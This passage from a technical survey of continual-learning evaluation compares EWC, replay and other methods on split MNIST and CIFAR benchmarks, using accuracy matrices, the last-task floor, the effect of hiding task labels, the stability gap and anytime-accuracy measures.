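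Accuracy on task 2 drops from 96% to 38% during stage 3 and falls only another 14 points after that. When accuracy drops this sharply, the first thing to check is what that stage introduced. The new digits may look like the old ones, or the method may have failed to protect task 2 at all. The model's errors would help to show which. If it now labels most 2s and 3s as 4s and 5s, it has become biased toward the new classes.

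Task 3 starts at 60%, and its curve is nearly flat. The model never learned this task well, although the forgetting score makes it look like the best preserved. The problem must have arisen in stage 3 itself, for example because the penalty was too strong to let the weights move or because there were too few training steps. Task 4 loses 10 points in its one remaining stage. Task 5 was measured only once, so its forgetting can't be assessed.

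Real per-task curves are uneven. In the permuted MNIST matrix that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato publish for plain sequential training, accuracy on the first task starts at 78.4%, falls to 52.5% after four tasks and rises to 62.7% after the fifth, although the network never trained on the first task again. By the nineteenth task it has fallen to 45.1%. The first and last points alone would not show the recovery.

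The small separate networks trained for each task have perfectly flat accuracy curves because later training cannot change an earlier network. Accuracy on the first task stays at 18.2% throughout. Each new network could start as a copy of the previous one, and by the fourteenth task the starting accuracy had reached 57.6%. Backward transfer is exactly zero, even for a network whose accuracy is barely above chance.

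Testing more than once per task adds rows to the matrix and points to the curves, and can reveal drops in accuracy between task boundaries.

### The last-task floor

Suppose a class-incremental model has forgotten everything except the last task. The last row then contains zeros and a single positive entry, so the final average is

$$\frac{A(T,T)}{T}.$$

A network that gets 99% on the last pair of digits and 0% on the other four pairs has a final average accuracy of 99 / 5 = 19.8% on split MNIST. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, a network that gets 77% on the last ten classes and 0% on the rest has a final average accuracy of 7.7%.

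These values almost exactly match the published results for plain sequential training. Van de Ven and colleagues report 19.9% on split MNIST and 7.7% on split CIFAR-100, and Hsu and colleagues got between 19.5% and 19.8% on split MNIST with three different optimizers. The assumed accuracies of 99% and 77% are also reasonable, since van de Ven and colleagues averaged 99.6% and 76.8% when they trained and tested a separate network on each task.

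The standard error in van de Ven and colleagues' split MNIST result was only 0.02 points over 20 runs, even though they shuffled the digits each time. The runs agree so closely because the network completely forgets four tasks every time, and almost any pair of digits is easy enough for it to reach about 99% on the remaining one, so the small error isn't evidence of reliable learning.

This floor is well above chance. On CIFAR-100, 7.7% is nearly eight times what guessing would give, yet a network can reach it by remembering only the most recent tenth of the classes. A method's score should therefore be compared with the floor. In the same experiments, SI barely beat the floor, scoring 21.2% on split MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-100, while LwF scored 25.6% on CIFAR-100, so it retained something from earlier tasks. The floor also falls as the number of tasks grows. Bayesian Gradient Descent scored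 3.8% on CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks, which is what a model would get with 76% accuracy on the last five classes and 0% on the rest.

In domain-incremental learning, a model that has forgotten the old tasks can still guess between the two labels that all tasks share. Its expected average accuracy on split MNIST is (99 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 59.8%, and van de Ven and colleagues report 60.1% for plain training.

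Plain training can end above the floor, which is the accuracy predicted for complete forgetting, if the training recipe leaves some old knowledge intact. Chaudhry and colleagues measured 38.0% for plain training on class-incremental split MNIST, with an intransigence of 29 points on the last pair. A joint model cannot exceed 100%, so the network got at most 71% on the last pair and must have averaged about 30% or more on the other four. It had only partly learned the new digits and still recognized some of the old ones.

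### The same average from opposite models

Two more invented models end with the same final average of 65%:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Learning accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Recent | 20 | 50 | 70 | 88 | 97 | 97 | 40 |

The even model reached 65% accuracy on each task and stayed there. The recent model reached 97% on each task, then lost most of its accuracy on the first task and about half on the second. More replay or a stronger penalty might help the recent model, but a stronger penalty would probably make the even model worse, because its low accuracy comes from poor learning, not forgetting.

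When models have similar final averages, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend the one with higher backward and forward transfer, which favours the even model. This makes sense if old classes matter as much as new ones and the stream will continue. It is less convincing if most inputs come from recent classes, or if the system can get a few labelled examples of an old task before returning to it, since Inamdar and colleagues found that a handful of examples can restore much of the lost accuracy.

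Rebuffi and colleagues found a similar contrast in experiments when they counted which classes each of their CIFAR-100 models predicted after ten batches. iCaRL predicted all classes almost equally often. A network whose features they froze after the first batch, so that only the output weights of new classes could change, was biased towards classes from that first batch. LwF was biased towards recent classes. A single average accuracy doesn't show whether a model favors early or recent classes.

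### Low forgetting without much learning

The even model has zero forgetting because its accuracy was never high. Chaudhry and colleagues found a milder form of this on class-incremental split MNIST. The table converts their results to percentage points. Their "EWC" is their own improved version of the method, and there are ten stored images per earlier class.

| Method | Final average | Forgetting | Intransigence on the last task |
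|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 55.8 | 8 | 77 |
| SI | 57.6 | 11 | 80 |
| Plain training with stored images | 73.7 | 30 | 3 |
| SI with stored images | 78.7 | 24 | 5 |

EWC has the lowest forgetting but also the lowest final average, so ranking these methods by forgetting alone would select the worst classifier. Its intransigence of 77 points means it got at most 23% on the last pair of digits, so the penalty protected the old digits but hindered learning the new ones. Adding stored images to SI more than doubled its forgetting, from 11 to 24 points, but raised its final average by 21 points because the network could now learn new digits.

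Even the full matrix hides some differences between models, because it counts each prediction only as right or wrong. Anwar and colleagues give the example of two models that misclassify an image of class 0. One assigns class 0 a probability of 0.48 and the class it predicts 0.49, while the other assigns class 0 only 0.05. Both score zero on that image, although the first has nearly kept the class and the second has almost entirely lost it. This difference matters for repairing a model, but not to a user who needs the right answer now.

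### When a harder test looks like forgetting

A class-incremental test usually covers all classes seen so far, so it gets harder with each row of the matrix. *Class-incremental learning* warns that this added difficulty "will incorrectly contribute to the forgetting measure", and uses average accuracy as its main score instead.

A model that guesses at random among the digits seen so far shows how large the effect can be. Its accuracy on the first task is 50% after stage 1, then 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and finally 10%. The standard formula gives 40 points of forgetting on task 1 and an average of 16 points over the first four tasks, although the model has learned nothing. If it guessed among all ten digits from the start, its accuracy would stay at 10% and its forgetting would be zero.

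Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, correct for this by keeping the test fixed. They define a cumulative accuracy $B(t,k)$, which is the accuracy after stage $t$ on the test images of tasks 1 to $k$ when the model may answer only with classes from those tasks. Cumulative forgetting is then

$$\max_{s\le t} B(s,k) - B(t,k).$$

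When tested on the first two tasks of split MNIST, the model always chooses among the digits 0 to 3, even after it has learned others. Random guessing therefore scores 25% on this test at every stage, so its cumulative forgetting is zero.

The single-head network described earlier answers 2 for a picture of a 0 but still ranks 0 above 1. Its answer counts as a mistake on task 1 in the ordinary matrix but as correct in $B(t,1)$. From replay experiments on CIFAR-100, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues concluded that this narrower, within-task forgetting was not the main cause of low accuracy, and that methods also need to get better at telling apart classes from different tasks.

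The correction changes the diagnosis but does not improve the classifier, which would still classify that 0 as a 2. It also gives the model some of the information that a task-agnostic test withholds. At $k = T$ the model chooses among all classes, but at $k = 1$ it chooses only among those of the first task, as it would if given the task label.

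## What hiding the task label does to the scores

On split MNIST, a network trained with EWC classifies about 99% of the test images correctly if it is given the task label, and about 20% if it has to choose among all ten digits. With experience replay, accuracy falls only from 99% to 89%. Two studies established this pattern by testing the same methods in all three scenarios. Experiments from 2026 largely confirm it, and a few exceptions help to explain it.

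### The two comparisons

In 2018 Hsu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on the digit pairs 0/1 through 8/9. They made four passes over each pair and repeated every experiment ten times. Only the output layer differed between the three scenarios. The table gives the final average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
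|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training (Adam) | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| SI | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| Replay, about 1,100 images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Joint training | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

Van de Ven and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2022. For split MNIST they used a network of the same size, but they drew new random pairs of digits for each of 20 runs and trained about five times as long on each pair. They also did ten runs of split CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks, using convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. Experience replay (ER) could store 100 images per class. Their generative classifier learns a separate model of each class and assigns an image to the class whose model gives it the highest likelihood.

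| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| ER | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
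| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8 | – | – | 46.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC and ER score almost the same on both datasets when they are given the task label, but without it ER scores more than four times as high as EWC on both. A paper that reported only task-incremental results would not show this difference.

Even with the label, EWC scored about half a point lower on each dataset than the very simple alternative of training a separate small network for each task. The difference is clear on split MNIST, but on split CIFAR-100 it is hardly larger than the uncertainty in the two averages. EWC's 99% score is therefore weak evidence that it solves a hard problem.

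Replay did not always work well on harder images. Deep generative replay, which trains a second network to imitate old images, reached 90.4% on class-incremental split MNIST but only 9.7% on split CIFAR-100. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that generating whole images works poorly when the images are complex.

The two studies agree closely but are not entirely independent. Hsu and colleagues ran EWC, SI and replay from storage themselves, but took their LwF and generative-replay figures from an earlier preprint by van de Ven and Tolias.

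### Replications from 2026

De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, repeated the comparison with and without the task label over five runs. On split MNIST, EWC scored 97.2% with the label and 19.8% without it. DER++, a replay method that stored 200 images in this test, scored 98.6% with the label and 71.1% without it.

The split CIFAR-10 experiment also tests whether poor image features explain the low scores without task labels. It used a frozen, pretrained image encoder and trained only the layers on top. Joint training on these features reached 92.2% over all ten classes, so the features were good enough to tell the classes apart. EWC still fell from 95.5% with the task label to 20.9% without it.

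Two other papers report nearly the same class-incremental score for EWC on split MNIST. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) reports 19.8%, and *Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) reports 18.9%. All five results are within two points of each other and close to the last-task floor of about 20%, despite differences in networks and training.

Cheng's paper also compares methods that received different information. EWC scored 18.9% without the task label, while a hypernetwork, which generates another network's weights from a signal about the current task, scored 98.8% when given the true task. Cheng uses this 80-point gap to argue that architecture decides whether a system forgets. The label could account for nearly the whole gap, however, because EWC reached 99.1% with it in experiments by van de Ven and colleagues.

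### How much of the drop is just a harder question

Joint training learns all the classes at once, so it has no earlier stage to forget, but it still loses accuracy without the task label. On split CIFAR-100 it falls 29 points, from 78.8% to 49.8%, because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among 10. ER falls 39 points, so the extra classes could account for about three-quarters of its drop. EWC falls 68 points, far more than the extra classes can explain.

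On split MNIST, joint training loses only 1.5 points without the task label, so almost all of EWC's drop and most of ER's must come from learning the digits in stages. This makes split MNIST a cleaner test than split CIFAR of how the missing label affects a continual learner, even though its images are much simpler.

The domain-incremental column is harder to interpret. EWC scores 63.0% on split MNIST, but a network that classified only the last pair correctly and guessed on the others would score about 60%. On split CIFAR-100, joint training does slightly worse with ten shared answers (46.9%) than with a hundred classes (49.8%), although a random guess is ten times as likely to be right with ten answers. This is probably because each shared answer covers ten unrelated classes, so the network has to memorize an arbitrary grouping as well as learn what the classes look like. Hsu and colleagues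 found that class-incremental learning was harder than domain-incremental learning, which holds for the continual learners here but not for joint training on CIFAR-100.

### Finding the task and finding the class

To classify an image correctly without the task label, a model has to get both the task and the class within the task right. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis on this decomposition, in which the probability of a class is the probability of its task times the probability of the class within that task.

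Suppose a network is given a picture of a 2. It assigns the pair 2/3 a probability of 0.3 and, within that pair, assigns the 2 a probability of 0.98, so the 2 scores 0.29 overall. It assigns the pair 8/9 a probability of 0.6 and, within that pair, assigns the 8 a probability of 0.7, so the 8 scores 0.42 overall. The network therefore predicts 8. If the test had given the task label (2/3), the network would have predicted 2 with a probability of 0.98.

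The split applies even to a network that never explicitly predicts a task. Its probability for the pair is the sum of its probabilities for the 2 and the 3. The probability of the pair and the probability of the correct class within it multiply, so their negative logarithms add. In the example, the loss on the correct class is $-\ln 0.294 = 1.22$, of which 0.02 comes from choosing within the pair and 1.20 from finding the pair. Kim and colleagues use this to prove that the class-incremental loss is low if and only if both parts are low. They acknowledge that the theory does not show how to achieve a low loss.

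Similarly, dividing a method's accuracy without the task label by its accuracy with the label gives a rough estimate of how often it finds the right task. ER scored 37.6% on split CIFAR-100 without the label and 76.4% with it, a ratio of about 49%. The table shows the same ratio for other results on ten-task CIFAR-100. The lower rows include HAT, which protects the weights that earlier tasks need and gives each task its own head, and CSI, a training method that helps each head recognize images from outside its task.

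| Study | Method | Accuracy with the label | Accuracy without it | Implied rate of finding the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Ven and colleagues | EWC | 76.3 | 8.2 | 11% |
| van de Ven and colleagues | LwF | 78.6 | 25.6 | 33% |
| van de Ven and colleagues | ER | 76.4 | 37.6 | 49% |
| van de Ven and colleagues | Joint training | 78.8 | 49.8 | 63% |
| Kim and colleagues | HAT | 84.0 | 41.1 | 49% |
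| Kim and colleagues | DER++ | 84.0 | 53.7 | 64% |
| Kim and colleagues | HAT with CSI | 92.0 | 63.3 | 69% |

EWC's 11% is about what a model would get by assigning every image to the last of the ten tasks.

These rates are estimates. For ER, the two accuracies come from separately trained models, one with ten heads and one with a single head. The single-head model may be worse at choosing the right class within a task, which would put the true rate above 49%. But the images whose task it identifies are probably easier than average, which would make the true rate lower. The rate cannot be below 37.6%, because every correct answer also identifies the task.

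*Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) separates the two skills better by measuring both on the same trained model. Task-inference accuracy is how often the predicted class belongs to the right task. Intra-task accuracy is the model's accuracy when only the output weights for the correct task's classes are kept. The paper compares ordinary class-incremental learning with a version in which the image style also changes from task to task. The style change made the task easier to identify, but it also raised intra-task accuracy on the first task. Ordinary class-incremental training had therefore damaged some of the knowledge within that task as well.

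De Haan and colleagues tabulated which classes their models predicted without the task label. The regularization methods put nearly all the output probability on classes from the latest task, and their accuracy on earlier tasks was close to zero. DER++'s accuracy was more even across tasks.

Kim and colleagues tested whether better task identification raises class-incremental accuracy. For each task, they measured how well the model's score separates that task's images from all others, using the AUC, which is the probability that a random image from the task scores higher than a random image from another task. Adding CSI to HAT raised the average AUC from 77.7% to 84.5% and class-incremental accuracy from 41.1% to 63.3%. CSI also raised accuracy within tasks from 84.0% to 92.0%, but if the model had found the right task no more often than before, this would have raised class-incremental accuracy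 only to about 45%. The other 18 points or so must come from finding the right task more often.

The same paper retested iTAML, which identifies a task from a group of test images. With one image at a time, its accuracy on ten-task CIFAR-100 was 33.5%, compared with the published 77.8% for groups of 20.

### Why protecting old tasks is not enough

EWC is meant to preserve what the network learned earlier. On split MNIST, that means preserving the ability to tell 0 from 1 while learning to tell 2 from 3. Neither ability helps the network tell 1 from 2, and van de Ven and colleagues suspect that this is why regularization fails without the task label.

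The problem would remain even if nothing were forgotten. Suppose one network is trained to distinguish 0 from 1, another is trained to distinguish 2 from 3, and neither ever changes. Given a picture of a 1, the 0/1 network assigns 99% probability to 1. The 2/3 network was never trained on a 1, but its two probabilities must add up to 100%, so it might assign 99% probability to 2. Nothing in their training determines which answer to use.

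Replay teaches the network to distinguish classes from different tasks during training. When a batch contains both a stored 1 and a new 2, the loss penalizes the network for confusing them. Kim and colleagues describe the stored images as examples of what does not belong to the current task. The generative classifier trains a separate model on each class and compares classes only at test time. It can compare an image's likelihood under the model of a 1 with its likelihood under the model of a 2 because the likelihoods are on a common scale.

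Missing comparisons cannot be the whole explanation, however. HAT also trains on each task without images from the others, yet Kim and colleagues report 81.9% for it on class-incremental split MNIST, about 60 points more than EWC usually gets. An important difference is that EWC trains all the digits in one output layer, so every step on 2 and 3 lowers the scores for 0 and 1, whereas HAT avoids this by training each head separately. This suggests that the lowered scores account for most of EWC's failure on split MNIST, and the missing comparisons for a smaller part. The two studies used different networks, so this division is approximate.

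EWC reached 92% on class-incremental permuted MNIST with all its outputs present from the start, which supports the same conclusion. The network never saw images from two tasks together in that test either. But each task's images are scrambled differently and look nothing like those of other tasks, so the task is probably easy to identify without direct comparisons.

De Haan and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't prevent the push on old scores because the push depends on the image, while the penalty depends only on the current weights. At any point in training, the penalty adds the same correction for every image, so it can offset the average push but not the push from each image. They tested this on the first two tasks of split MNIST, using a network small enough that they could calculate the full Fisher matrix instead of only the diagonal that ordinary EWC keeps. The full matrix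 protected the old task better, but the loss over all four digits still fell at first and then rose.

A stronger penalty can keep scores on earlier tasks from falling, but it also interferes with new learning. This happened with the version of EWC that Chaudhry and colleagues tested, which never learned the last pair of digits well.

### Replay-free methods that do better

EWC fails partly because it estimates a weight's importance by squaring the gradient of the loss. According to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026), this estimate almost vanishes when a network has learned a task well. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that class's score is −0.01, and its square is only 0.0001. The weights behind a confident, correct answer therefore get very little protection.

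One remedy for EWC reverses the sign of every output score while calculating weight importance, but leaves the training itself unchanged. In a two-class example, the reversal changes the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.01, and the squared gradient rises to about 0.98. On ten-task CIFAR-100 without task labels, the remedy raised EWC's final accuracy from 10.6% to 29.4%, averaged over three runs.

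When de Haan and colleagues claim that better importance estimates cannot fix the problem, their argument is about more accurate estimates of the Fisher matrix. Reversing the scores produces a different quantity, which gives extra protection to the output weights of the correct class, so this result need not conflict with their claim. Liu and Chang report no task-incremental accuracies, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the gain comes from finding the right task or from remembering the classes within it.

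Equilibrium Fisher Control, by De Haan and colleagues, turns EWC's penalty into a signal that acts on the network's activity while it processes an image, before the weights change. This lets the protection against forgetting vary from image to image. The method raised class-incremental accuracy on split MNIST to 51.4% without storing any images, though this is 20 points below DER++ with 200 stored images. The network has to settle into a stable state before each weight update, which takes a lot of computation and makes the method hard to scale.

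Hidekel and Raviv report a more surprising score, 80.3% for LwF on class-incremental split MNIST. Both earlier comparisons put LwF between 21% and 25%. Hidekel and Raviv's version appears to compare the old and new networks on 50 probe images from earlier tasks, whereas the original uses only images from the current task. If so, access to old images may explain the gap of at least 55 points. This would fit another result from van de Ven and colleagues, in which FROMP, which preserves the network's outputs on stored images, reached 77.4%.

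The strongest exception in Kim and colleagues' tables is OWM, which restricts learning on a new task to directions that do not interfere with earlier ones. It scored 95.8% on class-incremental split MNIST without storing images, but only 28.9% on ten-task CIFAR-100, where DER++ scored 53.7% with 2,000 stored images. Van de Ven and colleagues suggested that replay or templates might be necessary to tell apart classes that never appear together. OWM's MNIST result is evidence against this for simple images, but its advantage does not carry over to CIFAR-100.

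Researchers can also combine a detector for unfamiliar images with a method that prevents forgetting of earlier tasks, as Kim and colleagues did with CSI and HAT. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* argues that an ordinary detector ignores useful information, because it judges whether an image is unfamiliar without using examples of the other tasks. A continual learner with a replay buffer has those examples and can use them to identify the right task.

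### The same methods on a task-free stream

All these results come from streams with sharp boundaries. Van de Ven and colleagues also tested their methods on the gradual version of split MNIST, in which each pair of digits fades into the next and the first pair returns at the end. The table compares class-incremental accuracy on the two streams, averaged over 20 runs. SI, LwF and iCaRL needed modifications for the gradual stream.

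| Method | Sharp boundaries | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.9 | 43.1 |
| SI | 21.2 | 42.7 |
| LwF | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| A-GEM | 65.1 | 86.7 |
| ER | 88.8 | 93.9 |
| iCaRL | 92.5 | 95.9 |
| Generative classifier | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Joint training | 98.2 | 98.1 |

The families rank in broadly the same order, with replay and template methods still far ahead and regularization methods no better than plain training. When the model is given the task label at test time, the differences again almost disappear. Plain training reaches 97.2%, SI 98.6% and ER 99.5%.

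Plain training's score more than doubles, which is the most striking change. Van de Ven and colleagues do not report accuracy for each pair, so any explanation is an inference. The return of the first pair cannot explain the increase by itself. If the network forgot as completely as it does with sharp boundaries, it would classify only the first pair correctly instead of only the last, and would again score about 20%.

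The mixing of old and new digits probably matters more. Between steps 8,500 and 9,500, the network trains on the first and fifth pairs together and can learn to tell them apart. It then sees only the first pair for the last 500 steps. By then it should give those images a very low probability of belonging to the fifth pair, so training lowers the fifth pair's scores only slightly. At a sharp boundary, the network initially mistakes new digits for old ones, so training lowers the old digits' scores much more. A network that ended the stream classifying two of the five pairs correctly and the other three incorrectly would score about 40%, close to the observed 43.1%.

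The task-incremental results suggest that the gradual stream also protects accuracy on other pairs. Accuracy with plain training rose there from 84.3% to 97.2%, a gain of 12.9 points. Raising one pair from chance to a perfect score would add only 10 points to the average, so better accuracy on the returning pair cannot explain the whole gain. Suppressed scores cannot explain it either, because each pair has its own head in these runs. The gradual changes probably did less damage to the hidden layers that all the pairs share.

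## What evaluation at task boundaries misses

An accuracy matrix for split MNIST has five rows, one for each task boundary. If the network is updated 500 times per task, the matrix records the accuracy of five versions of the network and leaves out the other 2,495. This omission matters because, in many experiments, accuracy does not change smoothly between boundaries.

### The stability gap

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every update in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. For class-incremental split MNIST, they used experience replay with a buffer of 2,000 images and trained for about 500 updates per pair of digits. Each update used 256 new and 256 stored images. Whenever a new pair arrived, accuracy on the older digits fell sharply, then largely recovered while the network was still learning the new pair. They named this temporary loss the *stability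 gap*.

To measure its depth, they take the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any test after the model finished learning that task, and average these minimums. If $A(n,i)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after update $n$, and $t_i$ is the update that ended task $i$, the average minimum accuracy is

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\,\min_{n>t_i} A(n,i).$$

The result depends on how often the evaluator tests, as these averages over five runs show (in percent).

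| Time between tests | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 updates | 77.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 updates | 91.3 | 2.0 |

On split MNIST, testing every 100 updates misses a drop of 18 points. It gives 91.3%, the same as testing every 1,000 updates, an interval longer than a whole task. This suggests that most of the recovery takes fewer than 100 updates.

On split CIFAR-10, every earlier task fell to 0% at some point in every run. The interval between tests made little difference to the average, so the very low accuracies must have lasted longer than on MNIST. Still, testing every 100 updates missed the fourth task's fall to 0% in two of the five runs.

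The gap also appears when training makes only one pass through the data. On split CIFAR-10, replay reached a final average accuracy of 41.8%, although accuracy on every earlier task had dropped to 0% at least once. On split MNIST, the standard forgetting score was 5 points, although accuracy dropped by nearly 40 points within ten updates.

### Worst-case scores

Minimum accuracy covers only the earlier tasks, so a model that refuses to learn anything new can do well on it. De Lange and colleagues therefore combine it with the accuracy on the last task:

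$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\,A(t_T,T) + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\text{min-ACC}.$$

This worst-case accuracy was 77.7% for replay on split MNIST, which implies about 96.5% on the last pair of digits (0.2 × 96.5 + 0.8 × 73.0 = 77.7). At the end of a stream, it cannot exceed the final average accuracy. When replay was tested every 100 updates, the measure rose to 92.3%, so worst-case accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both used the same testing interval.

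To use either formula, the evaluator needs to know when each task ended. *Windowed forgetting*, proposed for streams without boundaries, is the largest fall in accuracy within any 10 or 100 consecutive tests, averaged over the groups of test images. The evaluator still has to choose those groups, but doesn't have to divide up the training stream.

A minimum is also sensitive to noise, because it takes the lowest of many test results, including any that are low by chance. On split MNIST, min-ACC was 72.3% with the full test set, 73.0% with 1,000 images per task and 69.4% with only 100. Testing after every update takes a lot of computation, so 1,000 images per task is a reasonable compromise. Accuracy on different tasks can also reach its minimum at different points in training, so the network's average accuracy may never have been as low as the average of those minimums.

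The usual forgetting score is a poor substitute for these measures. Its correlation with windowed forgetting is 0.86 on split MNIST but −0.37 on split CIFAR-10. De Lange and colleagues also trained on three rotated versions of MNIST. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, while minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

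### Why accuracy falls when a task begins

Replay has almost nothing to correct when a new task starts. Suppose the network gives a stored picture of a 0 a probability of 0.999 for the right digit. The gradient for that digit's score is −0.001. For a picture of a 2, which the network has never trained on, the probability of the right digit is close to 0 and the gradient is close to −1. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new images. As these updates lower accuracy on the old digits, the stored images produce larger errors and gradients, which pull accuracy back up, so replay preserves old knowledge partly by relearning it. De Lange and colleagues measured the gradients from stored images on split MNIST and found that they were near zero just after a switch, as expected.

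Methods without replay have the same weakness. The gradient of EWC's penalty for a weight is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)$, which is zero until the weight moves. LwF compares the network with a copy that is initially identical, so it also provides no protection at the first update. De Lange and colleagues found stability gaps for EWC, SI and LwF on split MNIST even when they gave the network the task label. GEM, the forerunner of A-GEM, corrects any update that would raise the loss on stored examples, but its gap on split MNIST was larger than that of ordinary replay.

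A bigger buffer does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on all the data from every task so far, and accuracy on the first of five CIFAR tasks still dropped severely whenever a new task arrived. The network was minimizing the right loss throughout, so the problem must lie in the path that training takes through weight space. Earlier research on trained networks suggested that there is usually a better path, along which the loss on old tasks stays low.

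Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found similar evidence outside image classification. They trained four reinforcement learning algorithms on pole-balancing tasks, again with full access to earlier tasks, and all four showed the gap. They also tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the weights before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed nearly constant along this line, although it dipped sharply during training. For the other two, it also fell along the line, so following the line would not always avoid the drop.

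The gap can occur even when the data distribution doesn't change. *Chunking* (2023) examines training on successive portions of a single distribution, and all but one of its plots show sudden drops at the start of new portions. Bigger changes make the gap worse, as the rotated digits show, but something about resuming training on new data is enough to cause it.

The output layer seems to cause most of the drop in accuracy on old tasks. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-100 into five tasks, trained with 2,000 stored images and withheld the task label at test time. They classified the test images from the same internal features in two ways, with the network's output layer and by the nearest class average, as iCaRL does. The largest drop on an old task, as a share of its accuracy before the new task, was 54.0% with the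 output layer and 13.9% with class averages computed from all the training images so far. The drop was 23.9% when the averages for old classes were computed only from the stored images.

They tested once per pass over the data, or roughly every 80 to 95 updates, so they may have missed faster drops in either classifier. The result is still consistent with the way training on new images lowers the scores of old classes. The features change more slowly than the scores.

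Attempts to remove the gap by changing the training procedure have had mixed results. Hess and colleagues combined replay with GEM's gradient correction in preregistered experiments and found no clear and consistent benefit. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes a method that temporarily amplifies the signals inside the network when its predictions are uncertain. This reduced the gap on MNIST and CIFAR without task labels, but in the main tests the network could train on all the earlier data.

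### Accuracy at any moment

A company can avoid exposing users to the gap by training a copy of its model and releasing the copy only once training is finished. But Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues argue that the gap is particularly harmful when a model learns online from a live stream, because people may query it while it is still learning.

A live stream may also have no task boundaries at which to test. An evaluator can impose them, but their placement affects the results. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) cut the same 40 weeks of network traffic into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days. They kept the model and training budget fixed, yet forecasting error and measured forgetting changed substantially.

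Hyunseo Koh and colleagues, who introduced the i-Blurry stream in *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference*, proposed testing at regular intervals and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. With $L$ equally spaced tests and accuracy $a_l$ at test $l$, the normalized area is simply the mean:

$$A_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l.$$

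In a hypothetical stream of 8,000 images, the first 4,000 come from five classes and the rest from another five. One learner updates after every batch, while another only stores images until a task ends, then does all its training just before the test. Each test covers the classes seen so far.

| Images seen | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
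| Steady learner | 70 | 80 | 84 | 86 | 66 | 68 | 69 | 70 |
| Late learner | 10 | 10 | 10 | 86 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 70 |

Both learners finish at 70% accuracy and average 78% across the ends of the two tasks, but the area under the accuracy curve is 74.1% for the steady learner and 39.4% for the late one. During the second task, the late learner gets 86% on the old classes and 0% on the new ones, or 43% overall.

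The area measure has become common on blurred streams. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* recommends it for task-free online learning, and *MePo++* (2026) reports it alongside final accuracy for CIFAR-100. Details of the calculation vary. *AIR* (2024) specifies a test at the end of the first batch after every 1,000 new images, with no extra test when the stream ends, so the average may leave out the final accuracy.

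With batches of 64 images, testing every 1,000 images means testing about every 16 updates, which is often enough to catch many stability gaps. But a brief gap has little effect on the average accuracy across tests. If accuracy falls from 70% to zero at one of 50 tests and recovers by the next, the average drops by only 1.4 points. Minimum accuracy is the better measure for a system in which a brief failure is dangerous.

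### Online accuracy and repeated labels

Evaluators can also test continuously on the training stream itself. The model predicts the labels in each new batch before learning from it, and the evaluator keeps a running average of its accuracy. This *online accuracy* needs no separate test set or task boundaries. It measures performance on the next batch, so it depends on how closely the next images resemble the last ones.

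In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed that a classifier can score well without looking at the images. On a stream of landmark photos in time order, with 10,788 classes, a "blind" classifier that only repeated the last label was right 50% of the time. Random guessing would be right about once in 10,000 attempts. Repeating the last label works because consecutive photos often show the same landmark, presumably since people upload several pictures of a place together.

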